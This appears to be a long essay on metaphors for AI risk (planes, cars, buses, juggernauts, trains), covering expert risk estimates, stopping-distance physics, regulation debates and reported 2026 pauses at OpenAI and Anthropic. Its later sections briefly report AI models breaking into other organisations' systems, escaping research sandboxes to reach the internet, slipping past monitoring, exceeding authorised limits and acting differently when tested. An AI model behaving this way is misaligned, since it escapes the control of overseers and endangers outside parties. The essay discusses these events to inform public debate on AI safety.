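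Unlike a plane's mechanics, AI developers can change a system while it is in use, but only as long as the system does not prevent them. Much of Russell's research is about this condition, and he describes his goal as AI systems "that are happy to be turned off". If he succeeds, his comparison of AI to a plane that can never land will no longer hold.

His metaphor also shows that the passengers have no choice. Anyone can skip an ordinary flight, but if AI companies build a system that could kill everyone, the people who objected face the same risk as the people who built it. Russell asks those who want AI as fast as possible and without regulation who gave them the right to take that risk without asking the rest of us. An optimist could reply that a delay also affects people who were never asked, such as patients waiting for a drug that AI might help discover. Both are good reasons to decide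 the matter publicly, but the metaphor leaves out the second because none of its passengers would be harmed by a delay.

### A one in ten chance of crashing

Raskin's plane metaphor comes from an interview he and Harris gave to the broadcaster Lester Holt in March 2023. Holt had mentioned a recent survey in which nearly half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Raskin asked him to imagine that half the engineers who built a plane gave it a 10% chance of crashing and killing everyone. Holt said he would stay at the gate.

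The research group AI Impacts carried out the survey in 2022. It wrote to about 4,300 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 responded. AI Impacts asked them to divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of human-level AI, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of extremely bad. The median answer for extremely bad was 5%, and 48% of respondents (Holt's "nearly half") gave it at least 10%.

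In talks that spring, Harris and Raskin made a stronger claim, that half of AI researchers saw a 10% or greater chance of extinction from our inability to control AI. This claim is based on a different question, about the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, but only 162 people answered, so half of them was about 80 people, some of whom may have been thinking of disempowerment rather than extinction.

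AI Impacts asked other respondents about extinction or disempowerment caused by AI for any reason, and their median was 5%. Losing control is one of those reasons, so it can't be more probable than all of them together. With so few respondents, the difference between the medians could have been chance, but they were 5% and 10% again when AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the wording. The concern is therefore real and fairly stable, but the median estimate doubles when the question mentions control.

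The respondents also differ from Raskin's engineers. They had published papers on machine learning, but most hadn't built the systems that worried people. Some people much closer to building those systems give similar or higher figures. Evan Hubinger, who used to lead alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in a post quoted by Tom's Hardware that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at over 10%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a figure of 10 to 25%, but *If Anyone Builds It* quotes him applying it to something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" on the scale of civilization, which people might survive.

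No one would let passengers board a real plane with a 10% chance of crashing. American controllers handle about 44,000 flights a day, so if every flight carried that risk, about 4,400 planes would crash every day. In reality, fatal accidents average about one a year, out of about 16 million flights. The accident figure must leave out small private planes, which crash far more often, so the two counts may not cover the same flights. Still, by these figures, a flight with a 10% chance of crashing would be more than a million times as dangerous as an ordinary one.

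### Measured frequencies and gut feelings

The accident rate is a frequency. Anyone who divides the number of crashes by the number of flights or hours gets the same answer, and the answer becomes more precise as planes keep flying. Establishing a low rate takes a lot of flying. After n hours without an accident, we can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/n accidents per hour. Joby reports more than 800 automated flight hours, and even if all of them were accident-free, the true rate could still be as high as one accident in about 270 hours. Joby would need 60 million accident-free hours to show in this way that its system was as safe as an airliner.

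Nobody can produce such a figure for human extinction through AI, because it hasn't happened. The survey numbers measure how strongly respondents believe that it will.

Huang objects to this. He criticized Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks and has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%. In the interview with Klein, Huang said that the figure was not based on science or research. "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific", he said, according to Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026). *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reports that he also called such predictions "hurtful".

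Hinton replied in October 2026 by telling *The Guardian* that you wouldn't get on a bus if someone told you it had a 10% chance of crashing. He said the point of giving numbers is to show that the risk is serious. Ajker Patrika's Bengali account of the interview includes his admission that we may not know exactly how serious it is. He has also told NDTV Profit's parent channel that his 10 to 20% figure is more of a "gut feeling" than a scientific estimate. He argued in a CNN interview that nobody can accurately calculate the risks of a technology that has never existed before.

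So the two men agree that the number is not a measurement. Huang is right that "10 to 20%" sounds like one, and a listener who has just heard about planes may well take it for one. But Huang himself told CBS that there was a "0% chance" of AI ending the world by 2030, and he has no accident statistics behind that figure either. Hinton's number covers the coming decades, so someone could accept both and believe that we are safe until 2030 but in considerable danger by 2045.

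Huang also said that all of Hinton's predictions had turned out wrong. That would matter if it were true, because a forecaster's record is one of the few ways to check a gut feeling. Hinton did predict in 2016 that AI would read medical scans better than radiologists within five years, and he said hospitals should stop training radiologists, which would have been a bad mistake. But he also worked on neural networks for decades while most of his field dismissed them, and today's leading AI systems are neural networks. Neither case is much evidence about the risk of extinction. Hinton replied that Huang wants to sell more chips, which is even weaker evidence, because a man with a financial interest can still be right.

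Expert guesses about rare disasters can be good or very bad. When the physicist Richard Feynman helped investigate the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, he found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to one in 100. By the time NASA retired the shuttles, they had flown 135 missions and two had been lost, or about one in 68. The engineers' guess was close, and the managers' was too low by a factor of more than 1,000. Even before the final record was known, the engineers' guess deserved more trust because they could point to parts that had cracked or leaked on earlier flights.

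Engineers can sometimes estimate a risk even when they have data from only a few flights. If Anyone Builds It notes that NASA requires a crewed launch to have at most a one in 270 chance of killing the crew. NASA can't check this by launching thousands of crews, so its engineers test valves, engines and parachutes separately and combine the failure rates in a model of the whole flight. AI researchers can already measure some components of the risk from AI, such as how often an AI system evades monitoring in a test, but they have no accepted model for calculating the chance of a catastrophe from those rates.

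Hinton's advice to refuse the bus requires only a rough estimate of p, the chance of a crash. Let B be what you gain by arriving and L what you lose in a crash. Boarding is worth it on average only if (1 − p)B is greater than pL, which means that p must be below B/(B + L). If you value your life a million times as much as the trip, the limit is about one in a million, so you would refuse the bus at 10%, 1% or 0.1%. Hinton's estimate could be 100 times too high and his advice would stay the same, but if it were a billion times too high, boarding would be worth it. Experts can fail to be even roughly right, as the *Challenger* managers did.

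The bus is also unusually easy to refuse, because the gain from one trip is small and another bus will come. A patient with a fatal disease may reasonably accept an operation with a 10% risk of death. People who expect AI to cure diseases and end poverty see their situation as closer to the patient's, with a much larger B. But the patient risks only her own life, and her surgeon knows how earlier operations turned out.

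Hinton's other point was that with AI "you don’t get a second chance". This separates AI from buses and planes more sharply than the percentages do. Planes became safe partly because people studied the crashes. After Flight 522, American regulators required extra warning lights on older Boeing 737s so that crews could tell the two alarms apart. Investigators traced a 2018 engine failure to a crack in a single fan blade, and they counted 15 other cracked blades found on engines of the same type between May 2017 and August 2019. AI companies can learn from smaller failures in the same way if they report them and let outsiders examine the records. They couldn't do so after the kind of accident that Hinton has in mind, so they would have to find the faults that could cause it before it happened.

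## The car with an accelerator and no steering wheel

Geoffrey Hinton compared AI to a car in April 2026, six months before he compared it to a bus that nobody would board. He was speaking by video link to the Digital World Conference in Geneva, a meeting about AI and social development. He said that opponents of regulation treat unregulated AI as the accelerator and regulation as a brake. "They want a very fast car with no steering wheel", he said, according to Digital Journal's *Unregulated AI like speeding with no steering wheel* (2026). He was blunter on the podcast *Big Technology*, where he called the comparison with a brake "nonsense" and said that regulation is the steering wheel, as quoted in Mind Revolution's *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*.

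### Why the choice of part matters

A brake slows a car, so anyone who calls regulation a brake concedes that safety slows progress, and can argue only about how much slowing to accept. A driver can steer without slowing down. If regulation is a steering wheel, people who want to go fast should want it more than anyone, because a fast car with no steering leaves the road sooner.

This is a good debating move, but it adds no evidence. Some laws work like a brake and others like a steering wheel. A six-month ban on large training runs would be a brake. Moving effort from one kind of research to another is closer to steering, and Hinton wants that too. He guessed in Geneva that "maybe one percent" of work on AI goes into making it safer. If developers raised that to 10%, their other work would shrink by about a tenth, so even this steering would slow them a little.

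Many rules both steer a technology and slow it down. In 1970 the US Congress ordered carmakers to cut the main pollutants in exhaust by about 90%. The carmakers protested that they couldn't do it in time, and Congress did postpone the deadlines, but from 1975 most new American cars had catalytic converters. The cars cost more, but people kept buying them. A law that made AI developers submit models to outside testers would probably push them towards models that can pass, and delay each release by the length of the test. It is therefore too strong to call the view that regulation slows things down "nonsense".

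Even a car with a working steering wheel can be going too fast to follow a bend. To follow a bend of radius r at speed v, a car needs a sideways acceleration of v²/r, and ordinary tyres on a dry road can supply roughly 7 metres per second squared. On a bend with a radius of 50 metres, that allows about 67 kilometres per hour, so a driver who enters it at 100 will leave the road.

Hinton has also asked for a brake. In October 2025 he signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. The image of a brake is also hard to avoid. Okic's UN news report on his Geneva speech says he insisted that regulation must provide the steering wheel, but its headline is *Time to apply the brakes to runaway AI, says pioneer*.

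Hinton told delegates that same week that a car with no brake is in trouble on a hill, "But you're in even more trouble if there’s no steering wheel." AESOP Academy (2026) credits this line to Yoshua Bengio. The UN report credits it to Hinton and mentions Bengio only as co-chair of a scientific panel that met in Madrid that week, and the UN's research institute helped organize the conference. Channel Africa's *AI pioneer urges "steering wheel" for AI as UN debates global rules* also credits Hinton, but it changes his wording inside quotation marks and lists the UN as a source, so it adds little independent confirmation.

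The line is doubtful as advice about cars. A driver whose steering fails can still brake, which is usually enough on a straight road but requires room to stop. Ayrton Senna's steering column may have broken before his crash, and although his brakes still worked, the wall was too close. A driver whose brakes fail on a descent has to keep steering until the road levels out or a gravel escape ramp appears, so steering can replace brakes only if there is somewhere to steer to.

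### Driving up a mountain in fog

Bengio's version of the car metaphor is mainly about how much room a driver needs. He was already using it in October 2024, when he told a conference in Montreal that there might be a precipice behind the fog and that we lack the scientific evidence to say (Lowey, 2024, *AI development is like speeding in a car*). *Introducing LawZero*, the 2025 announcement of his non-profit AI safety organization, gives a fuller version. A driver is taking loved ones up an unfamiliar, newly built mountain road with no signs or guardrails and steep drops on either side. They may be the first to come this way, and there is "an incredible prize at the top". Competition between companies and countries tempts the driver to speed up.

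Hinton's car was going downhill and would speed up if nobody did anything, whereas Bengio's is climbing and slows down as soon as the driver takes a foot off the accelerator. Bengio's version seems to fit today's training runs better, because each run uses expensive chips and electricity every day and ends when the developer stops paying.

The distance a car needs to stop is

d = vt + v²/2a,

where v is its speed, t is the driver's reaction time and a is the rate at which the brakes slow the car. The first term is the distance covered before the driver's foot reaches the pedal. The second is the distance covered while braking. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 35 metres to stop from 50 kilometres per hour and 97 metres from 100. Doubling the speed nearly triples the distance.

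Suppose the fog hides everything more than 50 metres away. A driver who wants to be able to stop for whatever appears must keep d below the visibility D, which gives a top speed of

v_max = √(a²t² + 2aD) − at,

or about 65 kilometres per hour. A driver doing 100 who sees a fallen rock at 50 metres travels 42 metres before braking even begins, and hits the rock at 92 kilometres per hour. The brakes are fine, but they get only the last eight metres to work in.

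Changing one condition at a time shows what would let the driver go faster:

| Conditions | Fastest safe speed |
|---|---|
| 50 m visibility, 1.5 s reaction, braking at 7 m/s² | 65 km/h |
| Braking improved to 9 m/s² | 70 km/h |
| Reaction time halved to 0.75 s | 78 km/h |
| Visibility doubled to 100 m | 102 km/h |

In AI development, visibility stands for how far ahead anyone can tell what new systems will be able to do. Developers get some of it from forecasts and some from testing models before release. Hinton compares predicting exponential growth to looking through fog. He said on the podcast that you can see clearly for "maybe one or two years" and have no idea beyond that. Real fog cuts off the view this sharply because each additional metre removes the same share of the remaining light. If 50 metres of fog halve the light from a lamp, 500 metres leave about a thousandth of it. Being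 able to predict next year's models is therefore poor evidence of how well anyone can predict models five years ahead.

Reaction time is the delay between seeing a danger and starting to respond. A company that catches one of its agents misbehaving may react within minutes, but governments usually take much longer. AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic worried in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. It also reports that President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI oversight when he returned to office in 2025, and took more than 16 months to issue a fuller one of his own. A government that needed 16 months to react would reach Amodei's danger before it touched the brake. The comparison is a little unfair, since Trump opposed such rules and was in no hurry to write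 them, and governments can act within days in an emergency. Amodei was also describing a possible danger that he had not actually seen.

Braking power is how quickly activity falls once somebody decides to reduce it. It varies a great deal. A developer can suspend a training run within hours but can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

Nobody can calculate AI's equivalent of 65 kilometres per hour, or of a plane's V1. There is no agreed unit for the speed of AI development, because test scores, spending and the length of tasks that models can finish all measure different things. Nobody knows the value of *a* for an industry either. The hazards are also harder to recognise than a rock in the road. Testers can examine a model that has a dangerous ability and miss it, especially if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Developers might even pass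 a point of no return and learn of it a year later, whereas a cliff edge is hard to cross without noticing.

The way the quantities depend on one another does carry over from cars to AI. If the driver's reaction time were 15 seconds, the safe speed in the same fog would be about 12 kilometres per hour, and the better brakes in the table would raise it by less than a tenth of a kilometre per hour, because the car would cover nearly all of its stopping distance before the driver braked. Similarly, a new power to halt AI development is of little use to a government that takes two years to decide to use it. This is a reason for governments to decide in advance what they will do if a test finds a specified danger.

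### Guardrails and good brakes

Bengio's own research is meant to help with visibility. His magazine article *A Potential Path to Safer AI Development* (2025) describes Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict but have no goals of its own. He calls it "headlights and guardrails on the winding road ahead". As headlights, it would help researchers find honest explanations for what they observe. As a guardrail, it would check each action an AI agent proposed and block any whose estimated risk of harm passed a threshold.

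The threshold would have to be very strict, because small risks add up over many actions, as they do over the years on Russell's plane that never lands. Ten million actions, each with a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm, would cause about ten serious harms even if every estimate were right.

Guardrails on roads have a similar limit. Engineers in the United States test a common type by driving a pickup truck weighing about 2.3 tonnes into it at 100 kilometres per hour and an angle of 25 degrees. The rail must absorb roughly ½m(v sin θ)² of energy, where m is the vehicle's mass, v is its speed and θ is the angle. At 200 kilometres per hour, the same truck would hit the rail with four times as much energy. A safeguard that developers have tested only on this year's AI models may fail on next year's, just as a guardrail may fail to hold faster or heavier vehicles.

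Someone also has to know where to put the guardrails. Bengio wants them "around the dangerous stretches that lie ahead", but the road in his metaphor is new and covered in fog, so nobody has surveyed it. Some dangers are easy to guess, such as AI helping people build biological weapons. People need headlights to find the others before they can put guardrails there.

Companies often use "guardrails" for the filters that stop a chatbot from answering certain requests, and politicians use it for laws. In a post reported by Scribner (2026) in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, Trump used it for himself, calling a strong and smart president the only guardrail AI needs. He also wrote, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A real guardrail is always in place and works without anyone noticing the danger or deciding anything. A president has to hear about the danger and decide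 what to do, which adds to the reaction time in the formula. Trump also wants to win the AI race, and his term ends in January 2029.

His view has some merit, because an alert driver can respond to dangers where nobody thought to put a guardrail. According to AP, Trump said that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, and the government had temporarily banned one of the company's more advanced models. This supports having an alert driver as well as guardrails, but not relying only on the driver.

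Trump has also said that the industry can police itself. In an interview reported by Common Dreams, Hinton responded by asking whether tobacco companies should have designed the warnings on cigarette packets, so that they could print them in tiny dark grey letters on black. AI companies know more than anyone about where their models might go off the road, so regulators need their help in placing guardrails. But the companies lose money if the guardrails slow them down, so somebody else should decide how strong the guardrails have to be.

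Some defenders of regulation accept that it is a brake but argue that good brakes let a car go faster. The formula supports this, since in the same fog a car with brakes half as strong could safely do only about 51 kilometres per hour instead of 65. Similarly, a bank might let an AI agent make payments only because it can freeze and reverse them. The brake argument is perhaps a better answer to Hinton's opponents than the steering wheel, because it accepts that regulation is a brake but denies that safety must slow progress.

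But a driver can cancel the whole benefit by speeding. In the 1980s, researchers compared taxis in Munich with and without anti-lock brakes, which keep a car steerable when the driver brakes hard. The two groups had about the same number of accidents, and observers who rode along found that drivers with anti-lock brakes drove less carefully. AI developers who treat each new safeguard as permission to release a more powerful system would gain no safety either, which is a more serious problem when accidents can't be undone.

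### Who holds the wheel

Cars without steering wheels now exist, and like Joby's Cessna they are not out of control. In July 2026, American regulators were clearing the way for driverless taxis with no manual controls, and eventually with no brake pedal, according to The Star's *Some robotaxis in the US approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026). DeMattia's *Feds Are Looking to Remove a Major Roadblock for Driverless Robotaxis* quotes Jonathan Morrison, who heads the road safety agency, as saying that it "doesn’t make any sense" to require such controls in a vehicle that no human will ever drive. The cars still have to brake, and Chemello (2026) reports in *NHTSA's Plan For Autonomous Car Brakes* that the agency is writing new procedures to test that they do so safely.

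AI development is more like a robotaxi than a car that can't be steered at all, because the companies' managers do steer it. Passengers in a robotaxi can't steer because the company that wrote the software has already decided how the car will drive. Hinton seems to agree, since he complained on the podcast that big companies with a duty to their shareholders are "sort of in charge of our future". His objection seems to be that the passengers have no steering wheel. Bengio's passengers are his children, his grandchild and his students, who didn't choose the drive up the mountain.

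Passengers sometimes need a steering wheel. DeMattia points out that a robotaxi may block an ambulance, and that moving it by remote control has its own dangers, whereas anyone on the spot could move it if it had one. A hospital is in a similar position if its AI system makes bad decisions and only the developer can change it.

Critics can object that a car, like a plane, has one driver, while many competing companies and governments are involved in AI. Within a single country, the answer is the same as for planes, since a law can bind every company, as traffic law binds every driver. No such law exists between countries. Sam Altman of OpenAI, who supported Amodei's call to slow down, wrote that the companies need their government's help with international coordination.

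Cars also come with licences, insurance and traffic police, so a listener may assume that AI has something equivalent. But cars didn't have these at first either, so the metaphor can also show what AI still lacks. Britain introduced driving licences in 1903 but didn't make new drivers pass a test until 1935, after a year in which more than 7,000 people died on its roads. However, Britain could take those 32 years because each crash killed only a few people. If Hinton is right that AI allows no second chance, the rules have to be in place before a catastrophe happens.

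The road also implies that somebody once knew where it led. Bengio's driver has no map. A driver can stay on a road without one by following the 50 metres in view, but that doesn't help in choosing which mountain to climb. The blogger Sans objects in *From Scientist AI to AGI Mythology* that Bengio never explains who built the car or why it is moving. Bengio does explain why it is speeding. He blames competition and the economic rewards that some people expect at the top. He is less clear about who built it, but he says elsewhere in his article that he contributed many of the advances behind today's AI, so he is one of the car's engineers as well as a worried passenger.

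The most serious objection is that a steering wheel is useful only to people who agree on where to go. Hinton and Bengio partly disagree. Hinton wants developers to build AI that cares about people more than about itself, while Bengio wants AI that makes predictions and takes no action on its own. One reply is that passengers who disagree about the destination still want to avoid driving off a cliff. A government could fund both men's ideas and require every developer to show that its systems obey a shutdown command, without first deciding what AI is for.

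This reply works as long as everyone agrees where the cliff is. Many people in the industry see superintelligence as the prize at the top of Bengio's mountain, while others think that building it at all is the fatal turn. Hinton said in Geneva, "We don’t know whether we can co-exist with super intelligent AI", and added that we are building it anyway. Passengers who can't agree whether to drive on or turn back need a brake so they can stop and discuss it.

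## The train that cannot be stopped

People who ask for a brake on AI often hear that nothing could stop it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic took this view in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, which is about how little anyone understands of what happens inside AI models. He called the technology's progress "inexorable, driven by forces too powerful to stop". "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it", he wrote, because he thought people could still choose what to build first, what to use AI for and how to introduce it to society.

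A bus is an odd metaphor for something that can't be stopped, since it stops every few hundred metres and passengers can press a button to request it. If a bus can't stop, either its brakes have failed, which a mechanic could fix, or its driver is afraid to use them, perhaps because a rival bus would pick up the passengers. Amodei's "forces" are mostly other people who are also building AI or paying for it, though the word suggests a mechanical fault.

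### A chariot that a crowd has to pull

Juggernaut, the English word for a mass that nobody can stop, comes from Jagannath, a Hindu god whose temple stands at Puri in eastern India. Once a year, worshippers pull images of the god through the streets on chariots so heavy that they are hard to steer or stop once moving. Medieval European travellers claimed that pilgrims threw themselves under the wheels, but some later writers thought any deaths were accidents in the crush. By the mid-nineteenth century, English authors were using the word for any merciless force.

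A temple chariot has no engine, though. In 1864 *The New York Times* printed a report of a procession in India where the chariot had stood in one place for a year and sunk into a deep hole. The crowd tried repeatedly but couldn't move it, because people were pulling at different times. When they happened to pull together, it rolled a few yards and stopped, and on the next pull it ran people over.

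A chariot pulled by a large crowd is deadly to anyone in front of it, but it moves only while the crowd wants to pull it. AI development also depends on a crowd of engineers, investors, customers and officials. One person who lets go of the rope makes almost no difference, so the chariot looks unstoppable to that person.

In *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990), the sociologist Anthony Giddens compared modern life to riding a juggernaut, "a runaway engine of enormous power". People can drive it to some extent if they act together, but it may escape their control and tear itself apart. It holds a steady course for a while and then swerves, though many of the passengers enjoy the ride.

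Giddens gave four reasons why nobody fully controls the juggernaut of modernity: designers make mistakes, operators make mistakes, actions have unintended consequences, and what people learn about society changes how they behave, so the knowledge goes out of date as they use it. He thought the last two mattered most, which suggests that better engineering would not be enough to solve the problem.

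Claims that AI cannot be stopped can be partly self-fulfilling. If the head of an AI company announces that nobody can stop AI, investors have a reason to fund it and rivals have a reason to hurry, which makes AI a little harder to stop.

### Switches and brakes

A runaway train seems to suit the claim of inevitability better than a bus or a chariot, because it is heavy, has an engine and can't leave its rails. But it reverses Amodei's metaphor, because a train driver controls the speed but not the direction. The direction depends on switches, the movable pieces of track that lead a train onto one line or another. A signaller has to set them before the train arrives, and safety equipment stops anyone from moving them while a train is passing over. So people outside the train make the few choices about direction, and they have to make them early.

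Some choices in AI cannot be undone, such as letting anyone download a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Most are less final, since a company can retrain a chatbot or withdraw it from sale. The train metaphor is useful because it leads people to look for the few decisions that nobody can undo, but it may also lead them to give up too early on decisions that can still be changed.

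Weight is not what makes a train hard to stop. If every wheel brakes, the greatest possible deceleration is

a = μg,

where μ measures the grip between wheel and rail, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The mass doesn't appear, because a heavier train also presses harder on the rails. Trains take a long way to stop because steel grips steel poorly and freight brakes act gently. A freight train travelling at 88 kilometres per hour may need about 1.5 kilometres, which works out at roughly 0.2 metres per second squared, against 7 for a car on a dry road.

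When only some of the wheels brake, the maximum deceleration is μg × m/M, where m is the mass resting on the braked wheels and M is the mass of the whole train. If a 200-tonne locomotive brakes alone in a 6,000-tonne train, the maximum is a thirtieth of what it would be with every wheel braking. Early American freight trains therefore carried brakemen, who ran along the roofs and turned a handbrake on each wagon. In the 1870s George Westinghouse developed an air brake that let the driver brake every wagon at once, and in 1893 Congress required railways to use such brakes at their own expense. Together, the invention and the law made American freight trains much easier to stop.

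Runaway trains are sometimes stopped. In Ohio in 2001, a driver climbed down from a slow freight train to set a switch. He thought he had left the locomotive braking, but it was pulling. The train ran for more than 100 kilometres with nobody on board. A crew chased it in another locomotive, coupled on to the last wagon and braked, which slowed it down enough for a colleague to jump aboard.

In 2013, a driver in Quebec parked a train loaded with oil on a hill for the night. He relied partly on the locomotives' air brakes, which hold only while a running engine supplies them with air. The engine caught fire, and firefighters switched it off. The brakes slowly lost pressure, and the train rolled down into the town of Lac-Mégantic, killing 47 people. Anyone who shuts down part of an AI system should likewise find out what depends on it. A company that suspends a model after an incident might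 discover that the model was also monitoring the company's other agents.

### Why technology seems to move by itself

All these images express technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and that people can only adapt to it. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner asked why so many intelligent people describe technology this way when people design, buy and operate every piece of it. He thought they had noticed something real, although he didn't believe that machines had a will.

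They had noticed drift, in which many people each make a sensible decision about one piece of technology, the pieces affect one another, and the result is something nobody chose. They had also noticed that a technology works only if its surroundings fit it. Cars need roads, petrol stations and traffic law, and once people have built suburbs around cars, even someone who would rather not drive has to.

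Winner also described "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their goals to suit the tools they have. A school that buys machines for marking multiple-choice tests may start teaching whatever such tests can measure. An AI company that has borrowed billions for data centres is in a similar position, because it now needs uses for them, whatever it originally wanted them for.

On this account, a technology is easiest to stop before people have arranged their lives around it, and stopping it becomes harder as they depend on it more, but never impossible. But in the early years nobody has a strong reason to stop it, and by the time the reasons are clear, stopping is already hard.

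Winner proposed taking technologies apart or disconnecting them for a while, so that people could learn what they had come to depend on. He called this epistemological Luddism, after the English workers who broke textile machines in the 1810s to defend their wages and trade. Such a pause can be worthwhile even if everyone knows it will end.

### Decades to spread

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject technological determinism in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they expect it to transform the economy over decades.

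Their argument depends on separating the invention of new AI methods from the building of products, and both from the slower process of people adopting the products and organisations changing to use them. Methods can improve very fast while the rest lags. American factories, for example, gained little from electricity for about forty years after the first power stations opened. Many owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the work.

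Adoption is slower still where mistakes do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a program for predicting sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, that did well in its maker's tests. When researchers checked it in hospitals, it missed two-thirds of the cases. Hospitals learn from such failures to be careful with the next program.

If the two authors are right about the pace, governments have time to react, and a bus moving that slowly is not very frightening. But a slow process can still be one that nobody steers. The authors therefore also need to show that institutions will use the time well, and they argue this from how societies made earlier technologies safer through rules, insurance and practice.

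Their account fits hospitals better than AI companies, which face fewer obstacles because their staff build the tool, understand it and can quickly change their own procedures. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years, models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree. Slow adoption elsewhere also doesn't protect against models that do harm during testing, as OpenAI's did in July 2026.

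### The pauses of 2026

That summer, an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" asked the US government to support a coordinated slowdown of the most advanced AI. More than 1,000 tech employees signed a petition calling for this after models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*.

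On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It had since resumed that training under tighter controls, but its largest planned run remained on hold, and it gave no date for starting it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that the company would "act unilaterally in the meantime" (The Tribune, *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*). One planned safety measure, a system for monitoring the models' reasoning, would take 20% more computing power.

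In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI again suspended training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company used the pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and restarted training on 1 October.

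METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

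In late September Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its best model, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had meanwhile written, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", adding that progress would still seem fast. He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, as some banks do with their supervisors. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments because some agreements between competitors raise legal problems. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic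 committed to the first step.

Altman agreed and promised the same access at OpenAI. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that this didn't commit him to any policy. President Trump refused. Altman replied to him, "But you could win the Nobel Peace Prize, tho", as quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary because a company can stop by itself, and mentioned that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns.

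Anthropic went further in November. It delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if necessary, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The company also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). That report adds that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving over 100 more.

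*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date and nobody outside will see training begin. Anthropic had also released two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. But the blogger still believes there was some delay, because the company had mentioned one of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

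Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning of the announcement. Index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that investors punish any company that brakes.

### When one company stops

These pauses refute the strongest version of the claim, in which no developer can stop even briefly without falling behind. OpenAI stopped twice and remained one of the leading companies. The pauses are much weaker evidence about whether the whole industry can stop, because a company can decide to stop on its own, whereas an industry needs an agreement, a way to check that members keep it, and some penalty for those who don't.

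A single company's pause also does little to slow the frontier, which advances at the pace of whoever is ahead. Suppose the leading company is L months ahead of the next one and pauses for τ months while everyone else carries on as before. Each new level of capability then arrives later by

delay = min(τ, L).

If the leading company is three months ahead, a six-week pause delays the frontier by six weeks, but a year-long pause delays it by only three months, because the second company catches up after three months. A pause by any other company causes no delay. The formula leaves out how rivals react. Those that copy the leader will slow down when it does, and others may speed up because they see a chance to overtake.

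Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also writes that they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of a hostile article. By the same formula, a pause by every American company would delay the frontier by a year at most. Yet the September essay expresses hope for "an extra year or two" for safety research. To gain that much time, the United States would have to slow China as well or lengthen its own lead. Amodei recommends trying both, through talks and limits on chip exports.

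Other companies have not obviously joined in. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, so customers could buy newer models while Anthropic was preparing to wait. The releases don't prove that Google was reckless, since they reveal little about how carefully it trained the models.

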